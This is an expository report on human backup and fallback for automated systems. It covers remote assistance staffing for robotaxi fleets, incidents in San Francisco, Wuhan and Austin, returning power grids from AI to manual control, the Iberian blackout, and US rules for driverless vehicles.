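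Having a human backup can also tempt engineers to leave out automatic protection. Uber's system delayed braking for a second, partly to give the operator a chance to take control. Without an operator, Uber would have had to find another way to deal with false alarms.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without the variability of human performance. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and operators fill the gaps. A count of human errors alone would miss cases like the Lion Air crew that landed safely without having read about MCAS in their manual.

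The case for removing the human backup is therefore strongest where people have only seconds to act and the automatic system can take a safe action on its own, as with emergency braking in a robotaxi or protection on a power line. The case is weaker for grid dispatch, where operators often have minutes to act and cannot simply stop the system. If operators are to remain the backup, the utility has to give them regular practice, working alarms and the authority to reject what the AI proposes.

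## Supervising driverless fleets from a distance

A robotaxi has no driver on board, so its operator employs people in remote centres to help when its software cannot reliably determine what to do. Most of them wait for a request, look at the car's camera images, answer, and move on to the next car, rather than watching any particular car. This avoids long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, but they join each situation partway through and have to understand it within seconds.

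### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

Companies use similar names for quite different remote jobs. Safety depends on how much the remote person can change the vehicle's behavior and how much network delay the job can tolerate.

| Type | What the person can do | What the car does | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Check the fleet's condition, send help, withdraw cars from service | Drives itself | Seconds to minutes |
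| Remote assistance | Answer a question, approve a plan, suggest a path | Drives itself, or stops and waits | Usually seconds, unless the waiting car blocks someone |
| Remote driving | Steer, accelerate and brake | Follows the commands | Tenths of a second, and less at higher speeds |

Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 4.7 metres at 35, before the remote driver begins to react.

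Markey wrote to seven American companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, rules out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck should pull over safely if nobody answers. Waymo's agents also give advice, which the car can reject. Waymo had built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

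Tesla goes further, saying in its letter to Markey that its remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour, if the car is almost stationary when they start. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. But an attacker who broke into the system might be able to move the car too, a risk Aurora cites as a reason to leave remote driving out of its design. Tesla's speed limit reduces but does not eliminate the harm an attacker or a delayed command could do.

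Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Markey's office treats the difference as a safety risk. The extra fifth of a second per round trip would be a risk in remote driving, but it matters little when an agent is answering a question, because the agent needs several seconds to look and decide. A long wait for a free agent can matter much more.

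### How many agents a fleet needs

The average number of agents busy at any moment is

requests per hour × hours needed to handle each request,

and a company needs at least that many on duty. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes one minute. Then

800 × 1 × (1 ÷ 60) ≈ 13 agents

are busy on average. If a citywide problem raises the rate to ten requests per car each hour, the number becomes 133.

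Even on an ordinary day, 13 agents would be too few, because requests do not arrive evenly. Under the standard formula for call centres, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, 80% of requests would have to wait with 14 agents, for about a minute and a half on average. With 20 agents, only about 6% would have to wait. A small reserve handles ordinary variation well but does almost nothing for a tenfold surge.

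If 70 agents were on duty during the surge, they could answer 4,200 requests an hour while 8,000 arrived. The backlog would grow by about 63 requests a minute at first. It would stop growing eventually, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. If every car stops until it gets an answer, the fleet settles into roughly this state:

| Agents on duty | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average wait before an agent responds |
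|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 240 | 560 | 13 minutes |
| 70 | 420 | 380 | 4.4 minutes |
| 100 | 600 | 200 | 1 minute |
| 133 | About 690 | About 110 | Almost none |

With 70 agents, nearly half the fleet is stopped at any moment, even though each question takes only a minute to answer. In a real fleet, fewer cars would be stopped if some could resolve their problems on their own while waiting, but more would be if stopped cars blocked others that then needed help too.

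Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per car each hour. Waymo says its interactions typically last seconds, so the capacity was probably higher.

This capacity is difficult to compare with demand. Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Hubbard's count for the third quarter of 2026 averages only 73 instances of help an hour across California. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, and the count may leave those requests out. A quarterly average also cannot show whether Waymo has enough staff for the busiest hour.

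### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, their confirmation requests spiked, and the backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on streets that were already jammed.

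The blackout was a common-cause failure. A single broken signal affects only the few cars that pass it, so a large fleet's requests for confirmation normally arrive at different times. When signals went dark across many districts, hundreds of cars requested the same confirmation at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

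ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Those stops total at least 53 hours. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Fortune (2026) put the whole local fleet at 800 to 1,000. SFCTA's figure therefore probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

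At least 63 cars needed someone to come and move them. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The surge also overwhelmed the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency crews. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie, by contrast, could contact Waymo's executives directly. At 5:46 p.m. he texted the chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

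Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced it had suspended the service a little after 7 p.m., more than an hour after that message. Lurie's texts about the cars continued for about three hours, so the suspension did not clear the streets immediately. The fleet was back in service by Sunday afternoon.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since the cars could evidently handle many dark signals. But Waymo had designed the software to request confirmation, so the number of agents Waymo needed depended on how often the cars sent requests. Engineers therefore have to test the driving software and the staffing plan together.

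Waymo has still not published enough for outsiders to check the plan. It gave regulators no count of stalled cars at a January meeting, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how long cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. It had published its worldwide staff and fleet totals two weeks earlier, but those do not show how many agents could help San Francisco during a surge.

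### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Police attributed this to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, according to The Express Tribune (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported that some passengers were stranded for hours.

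TechNode (2026) cites industry analysts who suggested that a fault in communication with Baidu's cloud computers, or a weakness in the software, had triggered an automatic safe stop. The official investigation was still under way then, and no final finding appears to have been published. The fault affected at least 100 of Baidu's more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. It may have reached a small part of the fleet or most of it, so the count does not establish the cause.

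If the connection did fail, more remote staff would not have helped, because they would have needed the same connection to reach the cars. In that case, the car's own fallback matters most. Several American companies say their vehicles can reach a safe stop without a connection, and Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If a car stops in its lane instead, someone else has to move it.

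How long a car keeps driving after it loses its connection also matters. If every car in a fleet stopped after 10 seconds without a connection, a 30-second network fault would halt all of them, whereas cars that could safely continue for two minutes would keep driving. However, a disconnected car cannot learn about a new road closure or contact an agent after a crash. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to continue on simple streets, accept no new passengers, and park before it reaches a place where it is likely to need help.

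Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan and then restored it gradually. The consequences also affected its competitors when China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

An agent who is available and connected can still be wrong. At about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

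According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car asked a remote agent whether it had encountered a school bus with active signals. The agent, who worked in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus, including one who had been waiting behind the Waymo.

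The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received old images over a slow connection. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, because the Waymo staff who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines. A typical network delay of 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the error, since it would not make a stopped bus with extended arms look like ordinary traffic. An unclear image or a hasty answer seems more plausible, but there is no public evidence for either.

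The case weakens the assurance that a car will reject dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Checking an answer about what something means is much harder, because the car requests that help when its own software is uncertain. In Austin, a wrong "no" could have put a child in danger, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car.

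One remedy is to require stronger evidence for a car to leave a safe stop than to stay there. For example, a second agent could review the scene before the car passes a possible school bus. But both agents would see the same images, so they might make the same mistake, and each extra review would add to the workload.

At the California rate of about 162,000 instances of help per quarter, even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 16 wrong answers a quarter. Most might be harmless, but the company would have to check its records to know. Waymo logs every interaction, and it withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. It measures agents on both speed and accuracy, which could reward haste if managers give speed too much weight.

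Retraining one person might not prevent another error of this kind. Waymo had already changed its software in a December recall over school buses, but Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. He expects the full investigation to take one to two years.

### Reducing requests and keeping staff in reserve

After the blackout, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If this let the cars in the earlier example handle nine out of ten surge requests themselves, the number of busy agents would fall from 133 back to 13. One decision about an outage could also apply to every dark signal in the area, so agents would not have to answer the same question thousands of times.

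Removing the step in which a remote agent confirms a car's plan is risky because agents sometimes catch mistakes. Before removing it, a company should check how often agents disagreed with the car and which of them was right. If agents almost never improved the plan, the confirmations added delay without much safety.

Cars become less dependent on help for particular tasks. Motional, another driverless-car company, says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This does not show that the total number of interactions fell, because other kinds of request may have grown. It is also weak evidence about rare emergencies, which give the company less experience to learn from.

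Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules for remote operations. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she argues that regulators must make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. In her view, the purpose of remote staff is to be there when the system does not respond as it should.

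Keeping ten times the usual staff at their desks would be expensive, but a company could train employees with other jobs to answer a few simple questions, or borrow agents from cities where nothing is wrong. Waymo already has four centres and moves work between them if one fails, but this helps with a surge only if the other centres have spare agents with the right training. A storm or network failure that affected several cities would leave fewer agents to borrow.

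### Suspending service early and clearing the streets

Suspending part of the fleet reduces demand immediately. In the example with 70 agents and ten requests per car each hour, the agents could keep up with

70 × 60 ÷ 10 = 420 cars.

The operator should therefore start withdrawing the other 380 before they get stuck. Under a similar policy, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre.

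A company could set the trigger for parking its fleet in advance, such as an average wait for remote help of more than 30 seconds for five minutes. Empty cars would park first, while those with passengers finished their trips. Without such a rule, managers must decide during the emergency whether to give up revenue and strand customers, and they may wait for the situation to improve. Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and then returned them to depots in waves, but only after many had blocked streets.

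Parking hundreds of cars needs planning too. If they all look for kerb space in the same district, they can add to the congestion they are meant to relieve. Some may also need help to park, so the operator has to start parking them while agents still have time to help.

When a driverless car cannot park itself, people nearby have to deal with it. San Francisco officials told the hearing that the city should not have to remove these cars and emergency crews should concentrate on emergencies. Waymo agreed that it relied on the crews too much. It says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but training does not help a firefighter who is on hold with its hotline for an hour. Waymo has since promised more training for hotline staff and a system that puts urgent problems first.

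A separate line whose staff do not also handle routine requests from cars would serve emergency crews better. Crews also need a way to move a car when nobody answers. An officer can get into a Waymo and drive it away, but not a Zoox or a Cybercab, which have no steering wheel. A low-speed remote control such as Tesla's could be useful for those vehicles if the network still works. If the network has failed, crews would need a control on the vehicle itself, protected against thieves and vandals.

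A driverless car that can still drive may not understand the people in charge of a scene. Fortune reported that in December 2025 a Waymo in Los Angeles drove into an active crime scene and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. An operator can keep other cars away by sending its fleet the boundaries of an emergency area, but this works only if the city provides those boundaries promptly and the operator acts on them.

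An earthquake could cause most of these problems at once by cutting power and mobile service and closing roads. Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, according to LexisNexis. Legal scholars quoted by Smart Cities Dive want emergency simulations before the next crisis. An operator could run one by replaying the December blackout with its current fleet and staff, cutting the connection to a tenth of the simulated cars, and measuring how long an ambulance would wait for a clear street.

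## Returning a grid or plant to conventional or manual control

A robotaxi company can suspend its service and leave its customers to find other transport, but a grid's customers have no substitute. At least seven people in Spain died as a result of a blackout on 28 April 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Three were members of one family, and the suspected cause of their deaths was carbon monoxide from a faulty home generator.

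Switching off a water system is no safer, because when the pumps stop, pressure falls, hydrants can run dry, and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through leaks. A hospital can keep running through a power cut because batteries and generators take over within seconds. El País, quoted by Carbon Brief, reported that the 2025 blackout paralysed telecommunications, roads and railway stations but did not affect hospitals.

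Engineers therefore plan for degraded operation, which means keeping the essential service going with simpler controls, lower efficiency or fewer customers. A hospital's generators might supply the operating theatres but not the air conditioning. A water company might run its pumps on a fixed schedule and rely on storage to cover the errors. If a town uses 500 cubic metres an hour and its tanks hold 6,000, of which firefighters need 2,000, the company has

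(6,000 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 8 hours

to get a failed pump working again. A grid stores far less energy relative to its demand, so its operators usually have minutes.

### Taking a failed AI controller out of service

| Step | What must already exist | How its absence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the AI is outside its limits | Written thresholds, and measurements that do not pass through the AI | Customers or neighbouring utilities report the problem first |
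| Freeze or discard its commands | A switch between the AI and the equipment, and a record of known-good settings | The equipment keeps carrying out queued commands after the AI stops |
| Hand over to conventional automation | A conventional controller that is already running on current readings | Output jumps at the handover, or the old software finds no workable solution |
| Hand over to operators | Enough trained staff, voice links, and switches that work by hand | Calls queue up, or a crew reaches a substation and cannot move the switch |
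| Restore the AI | A known cause, a clean copy of the model, and a person with authority to approve its return | The same failure happens again |

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to explain in their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or what they can see and hear.

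Freezing the AI's last commands works best when the AI was behaving well before it crashed. The freeze needs a time limit, because a pump filling a tank at a sensible speed will eventually overfill it if nobody changes the speed. If the AI may have been wrong for an hour, its last commands are suspect, and the system should return to known-good settings. Those settings can also be out of date, since a schedule that suited the grid on a spring morning could leave it short of power on a winter evening.

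Conventional control has to be able to start from wherever the AI stopped. Suppose the AI is running a boiler at 70% of full output and the conventional controller would start at 50%. Engineers usually prevent a sudden drop by having the conventional controller track the actual output while on standby, so that it starts at 70% and adjusts gradually. The handover is harder if the AI has been running a grid with less spare capacity than the conventional software needs. A grid therefore needs the same precaution as a Simplex system, whose monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still take over safely.

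Before the AI regains full control, the operator can repeat shorter versions of the original trial alongside human operators and the period of limited authority.

### A dispatch failure at the evening peak

Suppose an AI controller that sets the output of every power station stops sending new targets at 6:00 p.m. Demand is rising by 40 megawatts a minute and will peak at 6:45. Conventional frequency control still works and fills the growing gap from 1,000 megawatts of reserve. The largest power station produces 400 megawatts, so the operators need to keep that much in reserve to meet the N-1 criterion. If nobody responds, the grid stops meeting it after

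(1,000 − 400) ÷ 40 = 15 minutes,

and the reserve runs out after 25. Frequency then falls until relays start disconnecting customers.

The operators take five minutes to discover the failure and begin telephoning power stations. Each call takes three minutes, including the time to hear the instruction repeated back and log it, and adds 30 megawatts on average. One operator can therefore add 10 megawatts a minute.

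| Operators making calls | Grid stops meeting the N-1 criterion | Reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6:15 | 6:25 |
| 1 | 6:18 | 6:32 |
| 2 | 6:25 | 6:45 |
| 3 | At its limit by 6:45 | Not before the peak |
| 4 | Not before the peak | Not before the peak |

Four operators are enough only if they start promptly and the stations can respond at once. If the operators took 15 minutes to notice the failure, the reserve would have fallen to 400 megawatts by then, and they could only hold it there. A utility that had cut its evening shift to two operators because the AI handled dispatch would lose its N-1 protection by 6:25.

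A conventional dispatch program on standby would greatly reduce the need for calls, because it could take over at the next five-minute update. The utility could also pay factories to accept a 200-megawatt cut in an emergency, which would give the operators another five minutes.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Some emergencies develop too quickly for any number of operators to handle. The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives this sequence of events.

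| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
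| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power |

Operators had 22 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. Even if they had begun to act when the voltage first rose, they would have had only 79 seconds.

The cause was a failure to control voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Generators then disconnected because of the high voltage, so even less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose further.

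Several other weaknesses contributed. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and many generators had protection settings that disconnected them too early. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, even though it required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kilovolts, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025).

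Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them on manually. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, shows that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators had no time to connect the rest.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. It lists no AI system among the causes, so the blackout is not evidence of an AI failure. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, describes managing voltage and oscillations as well-established challenges. The blackout also does not show that AI would have helped. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically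 and having generators respond to voltage, and conventional equipment can do both.

It does show that a fallback can work as designed and still be wrong for the problem. Both countries' automatic defence plans disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little generation. Disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is too high, and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

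The operators' best opportunity came in the half hour before the collapse, when they damped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but these measures also raised the voltage. If an AI system is controlling a grid, the threshold for returning to conventional control should therefore depend on the remaining margin. Waiting until the first generator disconnects could leave only seconds to act.

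### Manual switching in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies in Ukraine. One company lost 30 substations for three hours, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* explains that the companies could not rely on their remote controls, so staff at the substations had to intervene by hand.

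The outage lasted hours rather than days because the companies had equipment that people could operate on site and staff who knew how. A company that removed its manual switches or most of its field crews after automating would lose this protection. But the companies were still operating under constraints two months later, so manual control was a temporary substitute. Their task was also easier than restarting a national grid, since the outage affected only a small share of Ukraine's customers.

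FERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator, asked eight grid organisations how they would restart after a blackout without SCADA or the software that analyses the grid. All said they could, but more slowly. This is only moderate evidence, because FERC chose organisations it considered competent and reviewed their plans without observing a restart.

Much of the extra time would go on communication. If 100 substations each report their voltage every ten minutes and a call takes one minute, the control room needs

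100 × 1 ÷ 10 = 10 people

just to take the readings, which SCADA normally collects in seconds. The organisations worried that mobile networks would be overloaded, and that satellite phones would have limited capacity and awkward delays. FERC also recommended backup power that outlasts the usual substation batteries. One organisation had planned to keep crews at certain base substations around the clock and send them to inspect others on fixed routes, so it would not need staff at every site.

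### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps and fans before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators begin with black-start units, such as hydroelectric plants that can start from batteries or a small diesel generator. These units supply a larger power station, and operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. This creates an island, a section of grid that runs by itself. Operators match the frequency, voltage and timing of neighbouring islands before connecting them.

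Errors in predicted demand can easily destabilize a small island. If a block of customers draws 20 megawatts more than expected, the error is 0.1% of demand on a 20,000-megawatt grid but 10% on a 200-megawatt island. Such errors are likely because many refrigerators and heaters switch on together when power returns after an outage lasting hours.

Spain could also draw power from neighbouring countries. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it re-energised its first substation at 12:43 p.m., ten minutes after the blackout, using power from France. Operators tried to build electrical islands from local power stations, but this failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which they had to restore from neighbouring areas. Red Eléctrica had power at all its substations by 4:00 the next morning and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00. Portugal began restoring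 its grid with two black-start plants and later received help from Spain.

According to Power Magazine, the causes of delay included some black-start units that were hard to start, failed voice links at distribution companies and power stations, and islands made unstable by solar installations that operators could not see or control. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

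An AI controller trained on normal operation may be useless during a restart. It would have learned from a large grid with steady frequency and nearly complete readings, but a restart involves small islands with many readings missing. An action that normally saves money, such as opening a lightly loaded line, could cut off the only supply to a power station that is starting up. Runs in the L2RPN competitions ended when the grid blacked out, so they gave the agents no training in restoring one.

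Developers could train a separate controller on simulated restarts, but they would have few real restarts to check it against. A safer use of AI is to search for good restart sequences beforehand, so that engineers can check them with conventional software. The organisations in FERC's study already test their planned sequences offline in this way. During the restart, the AI controller should stay disconnected until the grid returns to conditions for which engineers have tested the controller.

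### Emergency stops that reach many devices at once

An emergency stop seems the obvious safeguard for AI that controls thousands of small devices, but it can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose a company controls 200,000 home batteries, each supplying 5 kilowatts during the evening peak. If its AI starts behaving oddly and an engineer stops every battery, the grid instantly loses

200,000 × 5 = 1,000,000 kilowatts, or 1,000 megawatts.

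That would use up the entire reserve in the earlier dispatch example. Batteries that all stop at once can cut power to people who have no connection to the company, whereas a simultaneous stop by robotaxis blocks streets.

Germany found a similar problem in solar installations that used no AI. Its rules once required rooftop systems to switch off as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few such systems, but by about 2011 the rule could have disconnected several gigawatts at once, more than the roughly 3 gigawatts that continental Europe keeps ready for sudden losses. Germany then required owners of larger systems to change their settings so that the systems would not all switch off together.

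Small solar systems probably contributed to the Iberian blackout in the same way. Data from two inverter manufacturers show rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. Each system followed its own protection settings, but their combined disconnection increased the load on the grid's remaining generators. The panel recommends that new small systems be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

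A better stop command for the batteries would cancel the AI's control, hold each battery at its current output, and then reduce that output to zero over 20 minutes. The grid would lose 50 megawatts a minute, which other power stations could replace. The company should also send the command to one region at a time and protect it as carefully as any other control, because an attacker who could stop every battery at once could disrupt the grid without tampering with the AI.

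Some stops still have to be immediate. An overheating battery should disconnect itself, and a solar system should stop feeding a local line that has lost its normal supply, because repair crews may be working on it. Local sensors can trigger these stops in the affected devices without shutting down the whole fleet. The company needs to stagger the restart too, because if all 200,000 batteries began recharging at 5 kilowatts as soon as it cleared the fault, they would add 1,000 megawatts of demand at once.

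## Getting permission to operate

A company with a good safety case and a working fallback still needs legal permission to run its system. The rules differ on who certifies that the system is safe, what evidence that requires, how much control people must keep, and who can stop the system. Some authorities examine a system before it enters service, while others let the company certify it, then intervene if it turns out to be unsafe.

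### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA does not normally approve a vehicle before it goes on the road. If a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a dangerous defect, the agency can order a recall.

None of these standards sets a minimum for how well an automated driving system drives. Waymo adds its system to conventional cars with a full set of controls. Most robotaxis on American roads meet the equipment standards and need no special permission, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

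A manufacturer that leaves out required equipment can apply for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA then asks for the safety case, the operational design domain, the testing history, the fallback strategy and plans for dealing with emergency crews. The agency therefore demands more evidence about the driving software for a car without a steering wheel than for a driverless car that has one.

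NHTSA is trying to fill this gap by funding a $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects to develop these standards before the Trump administration ends, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

### The Zoox exemption

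Zoox initially certified for itself that its pods, which have no steering wheel or pedals, met federal standards. NHTSA began examining that certification in 2022, InsideEVs reported. In August 2025, the agency allowed Zoox to run the pods for demonstrations and closed the inquiry. One condition was that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the pods complied with all federal standards, according to NHTSA.

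Zoox needed a broader exemption to charge passengers. NHTSA published its application in March 2026, invited public comments on the application's merits and possible conditions, and announced its approval on 30 July. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers. The legal basis was that the pods are at least as safe overall as a vehicle that complies with every standard (NHTSA, 2026).

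The exemption also has conditions on how Zoox operates. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The pods may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an accompanying passenger.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
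- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can order every pod to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

The remote assistants must also be in the United States. Morrison told Reuters that the pod's equipment clearly exceeded the equivalent requirements, but NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The finding of equal safety seems firmer for the equipment than for the driving, which the agency will judge partly from reports on the pods in service.

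The exemption allows Zoox 5,000 vehicles over two years, which will hardly restrain it at first, since its fleet had 105 in July. NHTSA has stronger control through a series of "Operational Authorizations", which it can use to widen the service as the technology matures. Zoox still needs state permission where state law requires it. California requires permits from two agencies (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*).

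### The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead of applying for an exemption, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026). The company put a small number of the cars into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day to examine the data behind the certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 cars, although the Los Angeles Times found 45 registered in Texas at the launch.

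In its audit query, NHTSA asks how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver. It also asks whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls fitted, and whether passengers can move the car from the touchscreen, according to Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026). The query is not a finding that the car breaks the rules. But if Tesla fitted controls to certify the car and then removed them, it might have broken the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

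The brake standard looks like the hardest obstacle. It requires that the main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no pedal. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA accepted that software could count as a car's driver for some standards, but said it could not interpret the foot-control rule the same way. In June 2026, the agency proposed dropping the pedal requirement for automated vehicles. The current rule applies until that change is final, and a later change would not by itself mean that the first Cybercabs complied when Tesla certified them.

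On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight extra weeks and got until 30 October. It met that deadline, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA can still assess the argument, but outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla has a reasonable reading of the standards or has ignored some of them.

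Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 cars a year and slow the national service Elon Musk promises. Zoox's history suggests Tesla could compromise by withdrawing its claim of full compliance and accepting conditions, but NHTSA could also accept Tesla's certification or require a recall.

### Federal bills

Congress has not changed this system. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced in February, would stop states from banning automated vehicles and create a national crash database, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026).

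A broader transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would need a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, but they would still certify it themselves. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* reports that remote drivers and assistants would have to work in the United States and hold commercial driving licences. A person would have to ride in any automated truck or bus carrying hazardous materials or mainly children, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

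Despite that title, only a House committee passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2, and the full House never voted on it. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) expected Congress to extend the existing transport law instead. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

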